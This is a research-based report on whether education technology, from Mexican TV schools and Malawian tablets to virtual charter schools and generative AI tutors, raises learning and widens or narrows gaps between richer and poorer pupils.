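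Children get much less than 90 minutes of learning a week from the tablet sessions. According to Imagine Worldwide's *Building Education Foundations through Innovation & Technology (BEFIT)* (2024), handing out and collecting the tablets takes about 10 minutes of each half-hour session, and only about 60% of pupils attend on a typical day. That leaves the average pupil with about 36 minutes a week. Many schools used idle time to run more sessions, so pupils in the schools that started in September averaged 31 hours over the year.

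BEFIT, the Malawian government's website for the programme, describes the tablets as a supplement to teachers' instruction, and Wolf says the ordinary reading and maths lessons stay on the timetable. He also says teachers like the programme partly because it gives them "a little bit of a break". The software does all the teaching during that break, but children who would otherwise have been sitting idle, as some were, lose nothing.

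Teachers at Bridge International Academies, a chain of low-fee private schools in Kenya, read detailed lesson guides from a tablet instead of writing their own lesson plans. *Can Education Be Standardized?* (Gray-Lobe, Keats and colleagues, 2022) found that the chain hired teachers with less education and experience than those in state schools, and paid them less. Scripts can thus replace some of a teacher's training, though a teacher is still needed to give the lesson.

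None of these five programmes left a class alone with a screen. That was probably wise, judging by the trials in Pakistan reported in *Engaging Teachers with Technology Increased Achievement, Bypassing Teachers Did Not* (Beg, Halim and colleagues, 2022).

### Better teaching or more schooling?

All five programmes have encouraging results, but researchers compared their pupils with very different groups.

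| Programme | Comparison | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| TV schools, Mexico | People young enough to attend when TV schools became common in their area, and people slightly too old | 0.4 more years of education; hourly earnings 8% higher |
| Recorded lectures, China | People young enough to see the lectures, and people slightly too old | 0.85 more years of education; 0.18 SD in maths and 0.23 SD in Chinese; earnings 59% higher |
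| Live satellite lessons, Ghana | 70 schools with the lessons and 77 without, chosen at random | 0.23 SD in maths; no gain in reading fluency |
| Tablets, Malawi (first 500 schools) | Pupils at the start and end of the year; no schools without tablets | Share of pupils who could read at a basic level rose from 6% to 18% |
| Scripted lessons, Kenya | Winners and losers of a scholarship lottery | Primary pupils about 0.9 of a school year ahead after two years |

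The Mexican result mostly reflects the effect of staying in school, and only partly the effect of television. Fabregas and Navarro-Sola found that most pupils at TV schools would otherwise have left education after primary school. A teenager who spends three years in a classroom with a television and an adult learns more than one who spends them working in the fields. That is a large benefit to the teenager, but it doesn't show what would happen if a school replaced its teachers with televisions.

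Comparing TV schools with the standard schools that Mexico built over the same period helps a little. One more TV school for every 50 children in an area raised adult income by 468 pesos a month, and one more standard school raised it by 1,046 pesos. But a standard school has about five times as many pupils, so adding one is a much bigger investment. It is fairer to compare the gain from each extra year of education, which was 1,141 pesos a month for TV schools (468 ÷ 0.41 extra years) and 864 pesos for standard schools.

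A year at a TV school therefore seems to be worth at least as much as a year at a standard one, though the estimates are rough and the two kinds of school served different places. Standard schools added about 1.2 years of education, compared with 0.4 for TV schools, probably because more standard-school pupils went on to upper secondary school. TV schools had no measurable effect on how many people finished upper secondary, possibly because the teaching prepared pupils less well or because the nearest upper secondary school was too far away.

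Borghesan and Vasey (2024), in *The Marginal Returns to Distance Education*, tested replacement more directly by comparing TV schools with traditional schools where families could choose between them. Keen families might prefer one type, so the researchers used the distance to each school to separate its effect from the effect of who chose it. After one year at a TV school, the average pupil did significantly better in both maths and Spanish than they would have at a traditional school.

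This is surprising, because the TV schools had one generalist teacher, while the other schools had a specialist for every subject. Perhaps a well-made television lesson is better than an average specialist's. Pupils may also benefit from being in a small school where one adult knows everyone in the class. If the small school is the reason, a large city school would not get the same benefit by installing televisions.

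Ghana's trial gives the clearest evidence that technology can improve teaching itself. Johnston and Ksoll found that the lessons did not raise attendance or the share of class time spent on learning, so extra schooling can't explain the gain in maths. Pupils who left the programme after one year were still about as far ahead in maths a year later. Reading results were more mixed. Pupils got much better at naming letters, by 0.82 SD, but no better at reading a passage aloud.

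Even so, the satellite lessons added a second teacher rather than replacing the one in the room, who had received at least five days of residential training. The trial can't show how well a second teacher in the room would have done without the satellite. The programme was also expensive. Johnston and Ksoll conclude that cheaper, less technical programmes in similar places produced much more learning for the money, though the cost per pupil would fall if the equipment lasted the expected eight to ten years.

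China's results are the hardest to believe in full. It is easier to accept that the lectures helped than that they raised earnings by more than half. Fabregas and Navarro-Sola put the average worldwide return to a year of education at about 10% of earnings, so the extra 0.85 years would explain a rise of about 9%. The other 50 percentage points would have to come from better teaching for a few hours a week, or from something else that changed in the same counties at about the same time. Bianchi and colleagues allowed for several other rural school reforms and for existing trends in each county. But the government targeted poorer counties, and the estimates come from a survey of about 5,000 people.

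If the programme did help, it did so cheaply. It cost 11.1 billion yuan for over 100 million pupils, or about 111 yuan each. By comparison, rural secondary schools spent 884 yuan per pupil in 2000.

Much of the rise in reading in Malawi might have happened even without tablets. Imagine Worldwide reports an earlier eight-month trial with a proper comparison group. The share of second-grade pupils reading at a basic level rose by 8.1 percentage points among those with tablets and by 5.9 points among those without, so nearly three-quarters of the improvement would have happened anyway. If the same were true in the 500 schools, tablets would account for only about 3 of the 12 points. That is a crude guess, because the trial covered one grade and gave pupils about four times as many hours on the software.

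Imagine Worldwide also compared schools that started in September with schools that started in January. The September schools improved slightly more, but the difference could have been due to chance. Stronger evidence comes from several small randomised trials. Imagine Worldwide reports that one eight-month trial found gains of 0.34 SD in literacy and 0.15 to 0.29 SD in maths. A later two-year trial took place in only two schools, which the researchers chose deliberately. Chigeda, Levesque and Winiko (2020) warned in *Unlocking Talent in Malawi* that the trial's results might not apply to other schools.

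A much larger trial is under way and runs until January 2028. Gray-Lobe and colleagues randomly assigned 125 Malawian schools to get the tablets and 221 to carry on as before. They planned the first follow-up tests for June 2026 and expect to be able to detect an average gain of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

The Bridge result is very large and comes from a randomised lottery, but it measures the effect of attending a Bridge school, not of teachers reading from a script alone. The chain also checked on its teachers every day and had them work longer hours, which is itself a kind of extra schooling. Any of these practices could have helped.

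### When a stopgap becomes permanent

Even if these programmes help the children who take part, they could do harm later. A government that can put a television or a tablet in every classroom has less reason to train and pay teachers, so an emergency measure may become the normal way to educate poor children.

The best evidence for this worry comes from Mexico. The government opened TV schools because remote areas were short of teachers, and only a few hundred existed before 1980. In 1981 alone, the number rose from 694 to 3,279. After a constitutional change made lower secondary education compulsory in 1993, the government opened many more because they were cheap and needed fewer teachers.

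By 2004 the TV schools had spread well beyond remote villages. The Christian Science Monitor's *Mexico's answer to tight school budgets* reported that their enrolment had grown by 83% since 1995–96, compared with about 15% in other lower secondary schools. Most of the new TV schools were in or around the largest cities. Some had nearly 1,000 pupils, though the model was meant for at most 120. A school that large has enough pupils to employ a specialist in every subject, and teachers don't have to move to a remote village to work there. These schools' use of television could therefore be explained by its lower cost, but not by a shortage of rural teachers.

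TV schools still teach about 1.4 million pupils, a fifth of those in lower secondary education. In 2017, three-quarters of their pupils lived in highly deprived areas, compared with under 30% of pupils in standard schools. This is the pattern critics of AI tutors predict, with poorer children getting a screen and a generalist teacher while better-off children get a specialist for each subject.

Children in TV schools would not necessarily have been better off without them. Fabregas and Navarro-Sola found that education and earnings rose even in more developed areas that already had standard schools. In farming areas, TV schools didn't draw pupils away from standard schools. They may have drawn some away in more developed areas, though the estimate there is imprecise. These figures can't show how many standard schools the government would have built if television had not been available.

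More pressure might also have failed to produce the missing teachers. Before China sent out its recorded lectures, it had offered teachers extra money to move to poor rural areas. Many refused, and some of those who went taught badly, according to Bianchi and colleagues. Fabregas and Navarro-Sola note that bonuses and housing subsidies in other countries have also failed to close the gap at current levels of spending. Much higher spending might close it, but a country with little money for teachers can't easily try that.

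Some school systems gave up on teaching by television. Ivory Coast introduced it in every primary classroom in the 1970s, then cancelled the programme after practical problems and opposition from teachers. El Salvador had televisions in over 80% of its secondary schools in 1971, and American Samoa's entire school system relied on them in the 1960s. Both later abandoned televised teaching. So a stopgap can end, but we don't know whether qualified teachers replaced the broadcasts.

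There is little evidence that these systems went on to hire more teachers. Mexico did create thousands of jobs for monitor teachers, generalists who each replaced six to eight specialists, because every new TV school needed at least one. But in 2001, more than 30 years after the programme began, an estimated 40% of monitors had no formal training for the job, and many schools had a single teacher for several grades.

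Technology can also help train teachers. China's programme trained more than 800,000 rural teachers, at least one from every participating school. Quartz's *How solar-powered remote teacher training could help Ghana grow* reported that the foundation that ran the satellite lessons in Ghana used the same technology to train teachers. These examples show that a government or charity can pay for screens and train teachers at the same time, but not that the shortage shrank.

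Malawi will soon face this choice on a national scale. Its government plans to extend the tablets to all 6,000 public primary schools and eventually pay for them itself. Wolf puts the cost at about $7 per child per year, or $700 for a class of 100. If we assume, for illustration, that a teacher costs $2,000 a year, the same money would pay for about a third of a teacher and cut the average class from 100 pupils to 74. A teacher with 74 pupils still can't give each one much help, so the tablets could easily be the better buy. But the comparison will come out the same way each year, so a government could make a sensible choice every time and still never hire the teachers.

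The large Malawian trial may provide some evidence on whether tablets replace teachers, because Gray-Lobe and colleagues plan to record how many teachers each school has. If schools with tablets end up with fewer teachers than the comparison schools, that would be a clear sign of substitution. But if the education ministry responds to the tablets by hiring fewer teachers nationwide, both groups will have fewer teachers, and the trial will show no difference between them.

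## Did earlier education technology widen the gap between rich and poor pupils?

Earlier education technology sometimes widened the gap between rich and poor pupils, and it could do so in three ways.

1. Placement: schools put poorer or struggling pupils in courses with less teaching, where they learn less than they would in an ordinary class.
2. Take-up: every pupil has access to a tool, but better-off pupils use it more.
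3. Use at home: rich and poor children have the same device, but richer ones use it for more learning or have an adult who helps them.

The prediction about AI tutors is mainly a fear that poorer schools will use them in place of teachers. But differences in how many rich and poor pupils take up the tutors, and in how they use them at home, could widen the gap even if no school gives up a teacher.

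### Schools without classrooms

Virtual charter schools teach entirely online. Chalkbeat calculates that just over 600,000 American public school pupils attended fully virtual schools in 2024–25, most of them charters. That is about one pupil in 80, twice as many as before the pandemic.

Online charter schools employ teachers, but pupils see little of them. Mathematica's *Online Charter Schools' Operational and Instructional Practices* (2015) surveyed 127 principals. Each week, the typical school provided at most an hour of one-to-one help and three or four hours of live teaching, which is less than pupils in ordinary schools get in a day. It had 30 pupils per teacher, compared with 17 in public schools generally. A third of the schools offered only self-paced courses, which pupils work through alone. Principals named keeping pupils engaged as their biggest challenge nearly three times as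 often as anything else.

In 2015, CREDO, a research centre at Stanford University, compared the progress of pupils at 158 online schools in 17 states and the District of Columbia with that of similar pupils in traditional public schools. It estimated that the online pupils fell behind by an average of 180 days of learning in maths, a full school year. In 13 states, they also made far weaker gains in reading than their matches (Education Week, 2015). *A Closer Look* (Woodworth, Raymond and Lee, 2024) reports smaller but still large shortfalls from CREDO's next study, of 58 days in reading and 124 in maths. At that rate, a typical online pupil would make about two-thirds of a year's progress in reading and one-third in maths each school year.

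A "day of learning" is a converted test score, and the conversion depends on how much pupils normally improve in a year, which varies with age and subject. *The "Days of Learning" Metric for Education Evaluations* (Camilli, 2025) examines whether we can interpret the metric as growth within a school year. Standard deviations (SD) are a safer way to report effects. *Bricks and Mortar versus Computers and Modems* (Bueno, 2025) found that full-time virtual schooling in Georgia lowered scores by 0.1 to 0.4 SD, which would move a middle-ranked pupil down to between the 46th and 34th percentiles.

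Pupils at virtual schools also tend to drop out more often. UW Bothell's *Ferrare publishes study on for-profit virtual charter high schools* (2025) summarises 11 years of data from Indiana. Pupils at these schools were 12.6 percentage points less likely than comparable pupils to graduate in four years, and 9.7 points more likely to drop out. The median class had 180 pupils, compared with 24.5 in traditional schools. Ferrare and colleagues estimate that class size explains about three-quarters of the gap in dropout rates, or roughly seven percentage points.

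*Virtual Charter Students Have Worse Labor Market Outcomes as Young Adults* (Yoo, Domina and colleagues, 2023) followed about 800 pupils in Oregon who moved to a virtual charter school for ninth grade. They were 13.9 percentage points less likely than similar pupils to finish high school and 8.4 percentage points less likely to go to college. At about age 24, fewer of them had jobs, and those with jobs earned 17% less.

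### Would these pupils have struggled anyway?

Families often choose virtual schools in response to a problem. A teacher at New York City's online school told Chalkbeat that pupils come because of disabilities, caring responsibilities or difficulties at a previous school. These pupils might learn less than their classmates whichever school they attended.

For ordinary charter schools, researchers can often avoid this problem by comparing the winners and losers of admission lotteries. Virtual schools rarely need lotteries, because classroom space doesn't limit their enrolment. CREDO and Yoo and colleagues instead matched pupils whose records looked similar. K12 Inc., a company affiliated with schools that taught more than a third of online charter pupils in 2013, said fair matches were impossible to find. The objection is serious, though the company had an obvious interest in making it. Its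 spokesperson also told Chalkbeat that online pupils may do worse in state tests because they aren't used to taking tests in person. That could affect their scores, but not their graduation rates or earnings.

The Oregon study has some of the best matching. Yoo and colleagues compared pupils from the same middle school with similar family incomes, test scores and attendance. They calculate that a hidden difference between the groups could explain the results only if it mattered several times as much as family income. But once pupils have the same scores, attendance and school, family income may not predict much more about them, so a serious depression could easily matter several times as much.

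A hypothetical example illustrates how much selection might explain. Suppose a study finds that online pupils score 0.2 SD below similar classmates. Suppose also that a hidden crisis, such as a long illness, lowers a pupil's score by 0.3 SD at any school. If 30% of the online pupils and 5% of the classmates had a crisis, crises would explain 0.075 SD (0.25 × 0.3), or a little over a third of the gap. They would explain the whole gap if about 72% of the online pupils had one.

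Selection is therefore unlikely to explain the whole loss in test scores unless hidden problems are very common or very damaging. The agreement between studies in several states is only weak evidence against selection, since the same kinds of pupils may choose virtual schools everywhere. CREDO found a shortfall about twice as large in maths, which children learn mostly at school, as in reading, which they also practise elsewhere, and this is stronger evidence that the schools caused some of the loss.

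The lower earnings in Oregon are harder to blame on the schools. About two-thirds of the virtual pupils changed schools again by the following year, compared with a quarter of similar pupils, so many had only about a year of virtual schooling. Either that year did lasting damage, or many of these teenagers already had unsettled lives. Yoo and colleagues call their estimates descriptive rather than strictly causal.

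Even if virtual schools caused all of the harm, they would have done little to widen the national gap between rich and poor pupils. If 2% of poorer pupils and 1% of richer pupils attended them, and each lost 0.2 SD, the average gap would grow by only 0.002 SD. Pupils at virtual schools aren't all poor, either. Mathematica reports that white pupils were overrepresented in virtual charters nationally and that very few pupils were English learners. But the pupils in Oregon were poorer than average and had lower test scores, and in Ohio Ahn (2016) found that online pupils were more likely to take basic and remedial maths.

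These schools are also an imperfect example of placement because families choose them. They are better evidence of what can happen to pupils when a school provides very little live teaching.

### Retaking a failed course on a computer

Online credit recovery is closer to what people fear from AI tutors. An American pupil who fails a required course has to make up the credit to graduate. Many schools now let pupils do this by working through a packaged course on a computer, often in a room with a supervisor. Almost 90% of high school principals said they offered online credit recovery in 2014–15, according to The Hechinger Report, and they estimated that 15% of their pupils used it.

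In *Does Online Course-Taking Increase High School Completion and Open Pathways to Postsecondary*, Heinrich and Darling-Aduana (2021) studied a large city district in the Midwest for eight years. By 2016–17, pupils in its middle and high schools were earning about 20% of their credits online. High school pupils who took courses online were poorer than the rest, but the two groups differed much more in how well they were doing at school.

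| | Took a course online | Took none online |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible for free or reduced-price lunches | 82% | 76% |
| Black | 67% | 59% |
| Failed a course the year before | 84% | 52% |
| Average grade, out of 4 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| School days missed | about 25% | 17% |

Among pupils who had failed a course, those who took courses online were no poorer than the rest. About 83% of them qualified for subsidized school lunches, against 84% of the others. The district used the software for pupils who had failed, and poorer pupils failed more often, but it does not seem to have chosen pupils because they were poor.

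Whether a pupil who failed got a teacher or a computer depended mostly on the school. In some high schools nobody took courses online, and in at least one over 93% of pupils did. The share could also change sharply from year to year while the pupils stayed much the same. The district's coordinator said it cost more to put pupils back in a classroom. Most pupils also preferred the online course, because they could skip material they already knew and finish sooner.

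*A Look Inside Online Educational Settings in High School* (Heinrich, Darling-Aduana and colleagues, 2019) drew on observations of online high school classes and about 7 million records of online sessions. The district had recommended that teachers talk with pupils and give them individual help, but schools often lacked the resources to do it. Pupils who took courses online mostly had lower maths and reading scores than similar pupils who did not. The courses probably set back the least prepared pupils the most, so they may have widened gaps even among struggling pupils.

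Education Week (2022) reported from the same research that pupils who read below grade level spent less time actively working on their online courses. Older and more independent pupils were more likely to improve their grades. The district later cut back on online courses for ninth and tenth graders because they often read too poorly or could not manage their own work.

Pupils who took courses online were nonetheless more likely to graduate, and those who took only one or two were slightly more likely to go to college. But pupils who took courses online were less likely to enter a four-year college, and those who went to college tended to go to lower-quality ones. The Annenberg Institute's *Design Principles for Effective Online Credit Recovery* also cites a study in which people who had used online credit recovery later earned less than those who had repeated courses in the traditional way.

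Pupils who would otherwise have repeated the course with a good teacher may have lost a lot of learning, while those who would have dropped out may have gained a diploma, even if they learned little. Heinrich and Darling-Aduana present their results as descriptive because the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure.

Two randomised trials avoid that problem, because every pupil in them had failed a course and was randomly assigned a way to retake it. In Chicago, pupils from 17 schools who had failed algebra retook it in the summer, either online or face to face. Heinrich and colleagues report that 86% of them qualified for free or reduced-price lunches. The online pupils scored lower on the final test, and fewer of them recovered the credit. They had a remote teacher they never met in person and a mentor who supervised the room, according to AIR's *The Role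 of In-Person Instructional Support for Students Taking Online Credit Recovery*.

A trial in Los Angeles compared online courses that had a certified teacher in the room with ordinary summer classes. More than 1,600 pupils who had failed algebra or English took part in the summers of 2018 and 2019. According to The Hechinger Report, online pupils scored as well as the others on a test the researchers wrote, but fewer of them passed the course. In English, half of the online pupils earned the credit, compared with two-thirds in ordinary classes. In algebra, 62% of online pupils did, compared with 69%. Jordan Rickles, who led the trial, suspects that teachers in the ordinary classes passed borderline pupils who were trying hard, while the software did not.

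The Los Angeles result is evidence against the idea that pupils always learn less from online courses. But pupils did poorly in both kinds of class, getting only a third of the algebra questions right, and most online pupils did not get halfway through their course. Los Angeles also paid for a teacher as well as the software licence, so its online classes cost more than ordinary ones. The two cities used different online courses, so we can't be sure that having a teacher in the room explains why their results differed.

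### Who logs on when a tool is free

A tool can be free to everyone and still widen the gap if richer people use it more. *Democratizing education?* (Hansen and Reich, 2015) found this pattern in 68 free online courses from Harvard and MIT. American participants tended to live in richer and better-educated neighbourhoods than the average American. Among people who registered, those with more advantages were also more likely to earn a certificate. Both differences were larger among teenagers and young adults, who had the most to gain from a new way into higher education.

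The two differences multiply. If people from rich neighbourhoods are twice as likely to register as people from poor ones, and one and a half times as likely to finish once registered, they are three times as likely to earn a certificate.

*The Inequity of Opt-in Educational Resources and an Intervention to Increase Equitable Access* (Robinson, Bisht and Loeb, 2022) studied a school system that offered its pupils free online tutoring, on demand, from human tutors. Only 19% ever used it, and struggling pupils were much less likely to use it than higher-achieving ones. In a randomised trial with 4,763 pupils, messages to both pupils and their parents made pupils 46% more likely to use the tutoring, and course failures fell by four percentage points. But most pupils still did not use it. The study compares stronger and weaker pupils in one school system, so it is only indirect evidence about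 rich and poor. It suggests that an AI tutor as good as a human one could still fail to reach the pupils who need it most.

The clearest evidence on family income comes from the spring of 2020, when American schools closed. Many schools were already using Zearn, an online maths programme, in ordinary lessons. *The Economic Impacts of COVID-19* (Chetty, Friedman and colleagues, 2020) tracked how much progress pupils made on it each week. In richer areas, progress fell when lessons moved online but soon recovered. In poorer areas, it stayed about 50% below its earlier level for the rest of the school year.

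The software was the same before and after the closures, so its quality can't explain why the gap opened. But pupils no longer had a classroom in which a teacher told everyone to log on. Poorer children were also less likely to have a computer or a good connection at home, which probably explains some of the drop. Zearn's records measure completed work, not learning, and a pupil who stopped using the software might have done maths on paper instead. Still, it is reasonable to conclude that school had been making use more equal.

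Even equal use might not produce equal gains. In their review of earlier research, Oreopoulos and Low report that voluntary use of practice software is concentrated among the pupils who need help least, and that weaker pupils also seem to learn less per hour of practice. Suppose a strong pupil practises for 10 hours and gains 0.006 SD per hour, while a weak pupil practises for four hours and gains 0.004 SD per hour. The strong pupil gains 0.06 SD and the weak one 0.016 SD, so the gap grows by 0.044 SD. If a teacher scheduled practice in school and made sure both pupils did 10 hours, the gap would grow by 0.02 SD, a little less than half as much.

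### Computers at home

Giving poorer children a home computer has mostly not helped them, although researchers used to worry that they would fall behind without one. In *Scaling the Digital Divide*, Vigdor, Ladd and Martinez (2014) compared the test scores of the same North Carolina pupils before and after they got a home computer. They also compared areas that got high-speed internet at different times. Maths and reading scores fell by a small but lasting amount when the technology arrived. Since the children without computers were disproportionately poor, the researchers concluded that giving every child a computer and fast internet would probably widen the gap.

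Comparing each child with their earlier self rules out many explanations, such as richer families having both more computers and better-educated parents, but not a change that happened at the same time, such as a parent buying a computer because they started working longer hours. Fairlie and Robinson (2013) avoided that problem in *Experimental Evidence on the Effects of Home Computers on Academic Achievement among Schoolchildren* by giving free computers to a randomly chosen half of 1,123 California pupils who had none at home. The pupils who received one used computers much more, but the researchers found no effect on grades, test scores, attendance or behaviour.

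Peru was the largest customer of One Laptop per Child, a charity that designed cheap laptops for children in poor countries. In a randomised trial in rural Peruvian primary schools, Cristia and colleagues found that the programme raised the number of computers from 0.12 to 1.18 per pupil. After about 15 months, pupils with laptops did no better in maths or language, though they did somewhat better on tests of general reasoning.

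In *Laptops in the Long Run*, Cueto and colleagues used school records up to 2016 to follow up 531 of the Peruvian schools. The laptops had no significant long-term effect on academic performance, on whether pupils finished secondary school, or on whether they went to university. There was some evidence that pupils in schools with laptops moved up through the grades more slowly. Pupils got better at using computers, but their teachers made little use of the laptops in lessons despite some training.

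These studies are good evidence that a device alone does little for poorer children, but weaker evidence that it widens the gap, which also depends on how much richer children gain. The trials in California and Peru did not measure richer children's gains, because they gave computers only to children who had few or none. If richer children also gained nothing from their computers, the gap would have stayed the same.

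Virtual charter schools are a more direct example of how help at home could matter, because many rely on parents to do some of the teaching. Mathematica's survey of principals found that 78% of the schools expected parents to take an active part in teaching at primary level, 56% in middle school and 43% in high school. A parent who works during the day, or who struggles with the material, will find that hard. But the survey didn't measure what parents actually did, so we don't know how much more help richer children received.

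### When weaker pupils keep up or gain more

Some technology has helped weaker pupils at least as much as stronger ones. Examples include Mindspark in Delhi, the American programme in which pupils alternated between a tutor and software, and Linden's after-school programme in Gujarat.

All three programmes gave pupils a fixed time and place to use the software, with an adult present, which would have reduced differences in how much pupils used it. None of them replaced an ordinary maths lesson. The online algebra course in Chicago also had a fixed time and an adult in the room, but its software replaced a teacher, and pupils learned less.

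Woodworth and colleagues report that over a third of online charter pupils made more progress than similar pupils in traditional schools, and conclude that many pupils benefit. That figure doesn't show that virtual schooling helped any of them. Test scores vary a lot by chance, and no two pupils are exactly alike, so we would expect about half of the online pupils to do better than their matches even if virtual schools had no effect on anyone. If the schools set every pupil back by the same moderate amount, a third could still come out ahead. The school-level results are clearer. Only two of the 135 online schools did significantly better than their comparison in reading, and only one did in maths.

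Of the three ways technology can widen a gap, placement has the best experimental evidence of harm, from Chicago, but the Los Angeles trial shows that pupils don't always learn less. Evidence of unequal take-up is more consistent. It also depends less on finding comparable pupils, because researchers want to measure the selection that weakens the virtual school studies, and they can do so by counting who logs on. Unequal take-up may also be the more immediate risk with AI tutors. Poorer American schools have done slightly less than others to write rules and train staff for AI, so their pupils may be left to decide whether to use it.

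## How well do generative AI tutors teach?

Pupils who use a generative AI tutor in organised sessions usually learn more than similar pupils who revise alone or get no extra help. That is promising for children who would otherwise have no tutor. But these results don't show whether an AI tutor teaches as well as a classroom teacher, because hardly any trials have compared the two.

### Right answers with a chatbot open

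A pupil who gets 20 maths problems right with a chatbot open may have learned to solve them or may have copied the answers, and finding out which requires a test without the chatbot. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test of nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. Over four 90-minute sessions, which the psychology news site PsyPost dates to autumn 2023, pupils practised maths their teachers had already covered. Then they took a test without help.

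Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, describes the three groups. One practised with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, a similar chatbot that drew on material from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The third had only textbooks and notes. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the results.

| Practised with | Practice problems solved, compared with the textbook group | Test score without help |
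|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | About the same |

A school that looked only at the practice sessions would have thought both chatbots were excellent. Bastani and colleagues think pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch" and so missed the practice they needed. The hints in GPT Tutor prevented most of the harm, but its users learned no more than pupils with a textbook, despite solving more than twice as many practice problems.

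Ordinary chatbots don't always harm learning, though. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 0.28 SD higher on a test straight afterwards and 0.21 SD higher a week later, both times without AI.

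Most of the students who used the chatbot mainly asked for explanations. About 9% mainly had it write for them, and a week later, when they had to write without it, their essays were no longer better than other students'. Students chose how to use the chatbot, so those who delegated the writing may have been less interested to begin with. The task probably matters too. A clear explanation may be enough to learn what gene editing is, but pupils have to practice solving equations themselves to get better at it.

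Students can also learn to use a chatbot well. Gallegos found that guidance on using an AI assistant for learning raised final-exam scores by 0.21 SD at a Chilean university.

### Sierra Leone, Nigeria and Ghana

The largest of the trials in poorer countries took place in 12 government-supported secondary schools in Sierra Leone. Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI randomly chose half of 48 maths classes in grades 7 and 8 to use Google's chatbot in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks (*Teaching with Gemini*, 2026). The pupils used its Guided Learning version, which mostly asks questions that lead towards an answer. The other classes had their normal lessons.

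Teachers did a lot of work in the Gemini lessons. They set the aims, planned the activity and wrote the first prompts for pupils to type. In class they introduced the topic, then walked around while pairs of pupils worked at a shared tablet or computer. At the end they led a discussion and summed up.

Pupils in the Gemini classes finished 0.26 standard deviations (SD) ahead in maths, enough to move a middle-ranked pupil to about the 60th percentile. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. Google equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of normal progress, but that figure is so large partly because pupils in poor countries tend to learn little in a normal year.

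Pupils who were already good at maths gained much more than pupils who were behind. By the trial's estimates, a pupil who started one standard deviation (SD) above average gained about 0.45 SD, while one who started the same distance below gained only about 0.06 SD. The gap between those two pupils would grow by 0.39 SD in eight weeks. These estimates are for stronger and weaker pupils at similar schools, so they don't measure the gap between rich and poor pupils. But a tutor that helps mainly the strongest pupils is unlikely to help many poor children catch up.

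The average also combines very different results for the two grades, which are reported separately only in the appendix. Grade 8 pupils gained about 0.35 SD, while grade 7 pupils ended up 0.08 SD behind their comparison group. Only 16 of the classes were in grade 7, so that small loss may not be real, but there is no sign that the younger pupils benefited.

Google suspects that weak reading holds some pupils back, but in this trial pupils with low reading scores gained about as much as the others, perhaps because their partners read the screen for them.

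It isn't clear how much of the gain came from Gemini itself. Teachers in both groups had the same training, but only the Gemini classes had the new lesson format, including pair work and class discussion. Some of that might have helped without a chatbot. *Teaching with Gemini* acknowledges this, calling teachers' contributions "as essential" as the technology.

In Nigeria, the World Bank tested a six-week after-school programme in which secondary pupils practised English with Microsoft Copilot while teachers guided them. *From chalkboards to chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) reports that pupils gained 0.31 standard deviations on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, and 0.23 in English alone. Girls and pupils who started with better results gained most.

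The comparison pupils in Nigeria had no after-school programme, so the gain includes the benefit of extra time on English with a teacher. A third group with the same teachers and no AI would have shown how much Copilot added.

*Effective and Scalable Math Support* (2024) reports on pupils in grades 3 to 9 in Ghana who used Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp, for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months. The sessions took place in study hall, on top of normal maths lessons. These pupils gained 0.37 SD more than pupils at similar schools who didn't use Rori. The study included only 11 schools, so one unusually good maths department could have noticeably affected the result. The schools also belonged to Rising Academies, which created Rori.

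Rori is a borderline case of a generative AI tutor. It takes pupils through more than 500 short lessons in a set curriculum, much as computer-assisted learning does, though pupils can also chat with it about their goals. The Ghanaian result is therefore weaker evidence about open-ended conversation with a chatbot than the results from Sierra Leone and Nigeria are.

### Science revision in England

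English pupils have also learned from an AI tutor in a shorter trial. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026) tested Medly, which sets practice questions for GCSEs (the exams pupils take at 16) and marks written answers. Pupils in Years 9 and 10 revised one science topic for half an hour a week over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each pupil to revise with Medly or with any other resource, such as a textbook or BBC Bitesize.

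The Medly group averaged about 14 marks out of 35 on the final test, and the other group about 11.4, a difference of 0.33 SD. A year of intensive tutoring has an effect of similar size, but on a very different kind of test. Medly's pupils spent only two hours on a topic such as electrolysis and then answered five questions on it. A pupil can improve quickly on a test that narrow without getting much better at chemistry as a whole.

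The result for disadvantaged pupils is encouraging but uncertain. Pupils eligible for free school meals gained 0.28 SD and other pupils gained 0.35 SD, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the trial was too small to rule out a difference as large as the average gain.

About 31% of pupils did not take the final test, including 28% of the Medly group. If the absent Medly pupils would have gained nothing, the average gain for everyone assigned to Medly would fall from 0.33 to about 0.24 SD. It could be lower still if pupils who struggled with Medly were especially likely to drop out. AI marked the tests, and the marks were checked by class teachers, who may have known which pupils had used Medly. Medly paid for the evaluation, and Harrison and colleagues call the results preliminary.

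### Against human tutors

Only one of the school trials compares an AI tutor directly with human tutors. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and Eedi worked with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Eedi is a maths platform on which pupils answer multiple-choice questions. When a pupil got the first question on a topic wrong, one of three things happened:

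- Pupils in the comparison group got a hint that Eedi had written in advance for that mistake.
- Pupils in the tutoring group sometimes chatted online with an experienced human tutor.
- At other times they chatted with LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, while a human tutor checked every message before it went out.

The 74 pupils in the tutoring group switched between the two kinds of tutor at random from session to session, and the screen looked the same either way.

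| Help after a wrong answer | Right on the second try | Right on the first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65% | 56% |
| Human tutor | 91% | 61% |
| LearnLM with a human checking | 93% | 66% |

Both kinds of tutoring were far better than a hint at correcting the immediate mistake. The last column is a better measure of learning, because pupils had no help with the new question. LearnLM led human tutors on that measure by 5.5 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead. This suggests that the checked AI was about as good as a tutor working alone, and possibly better.

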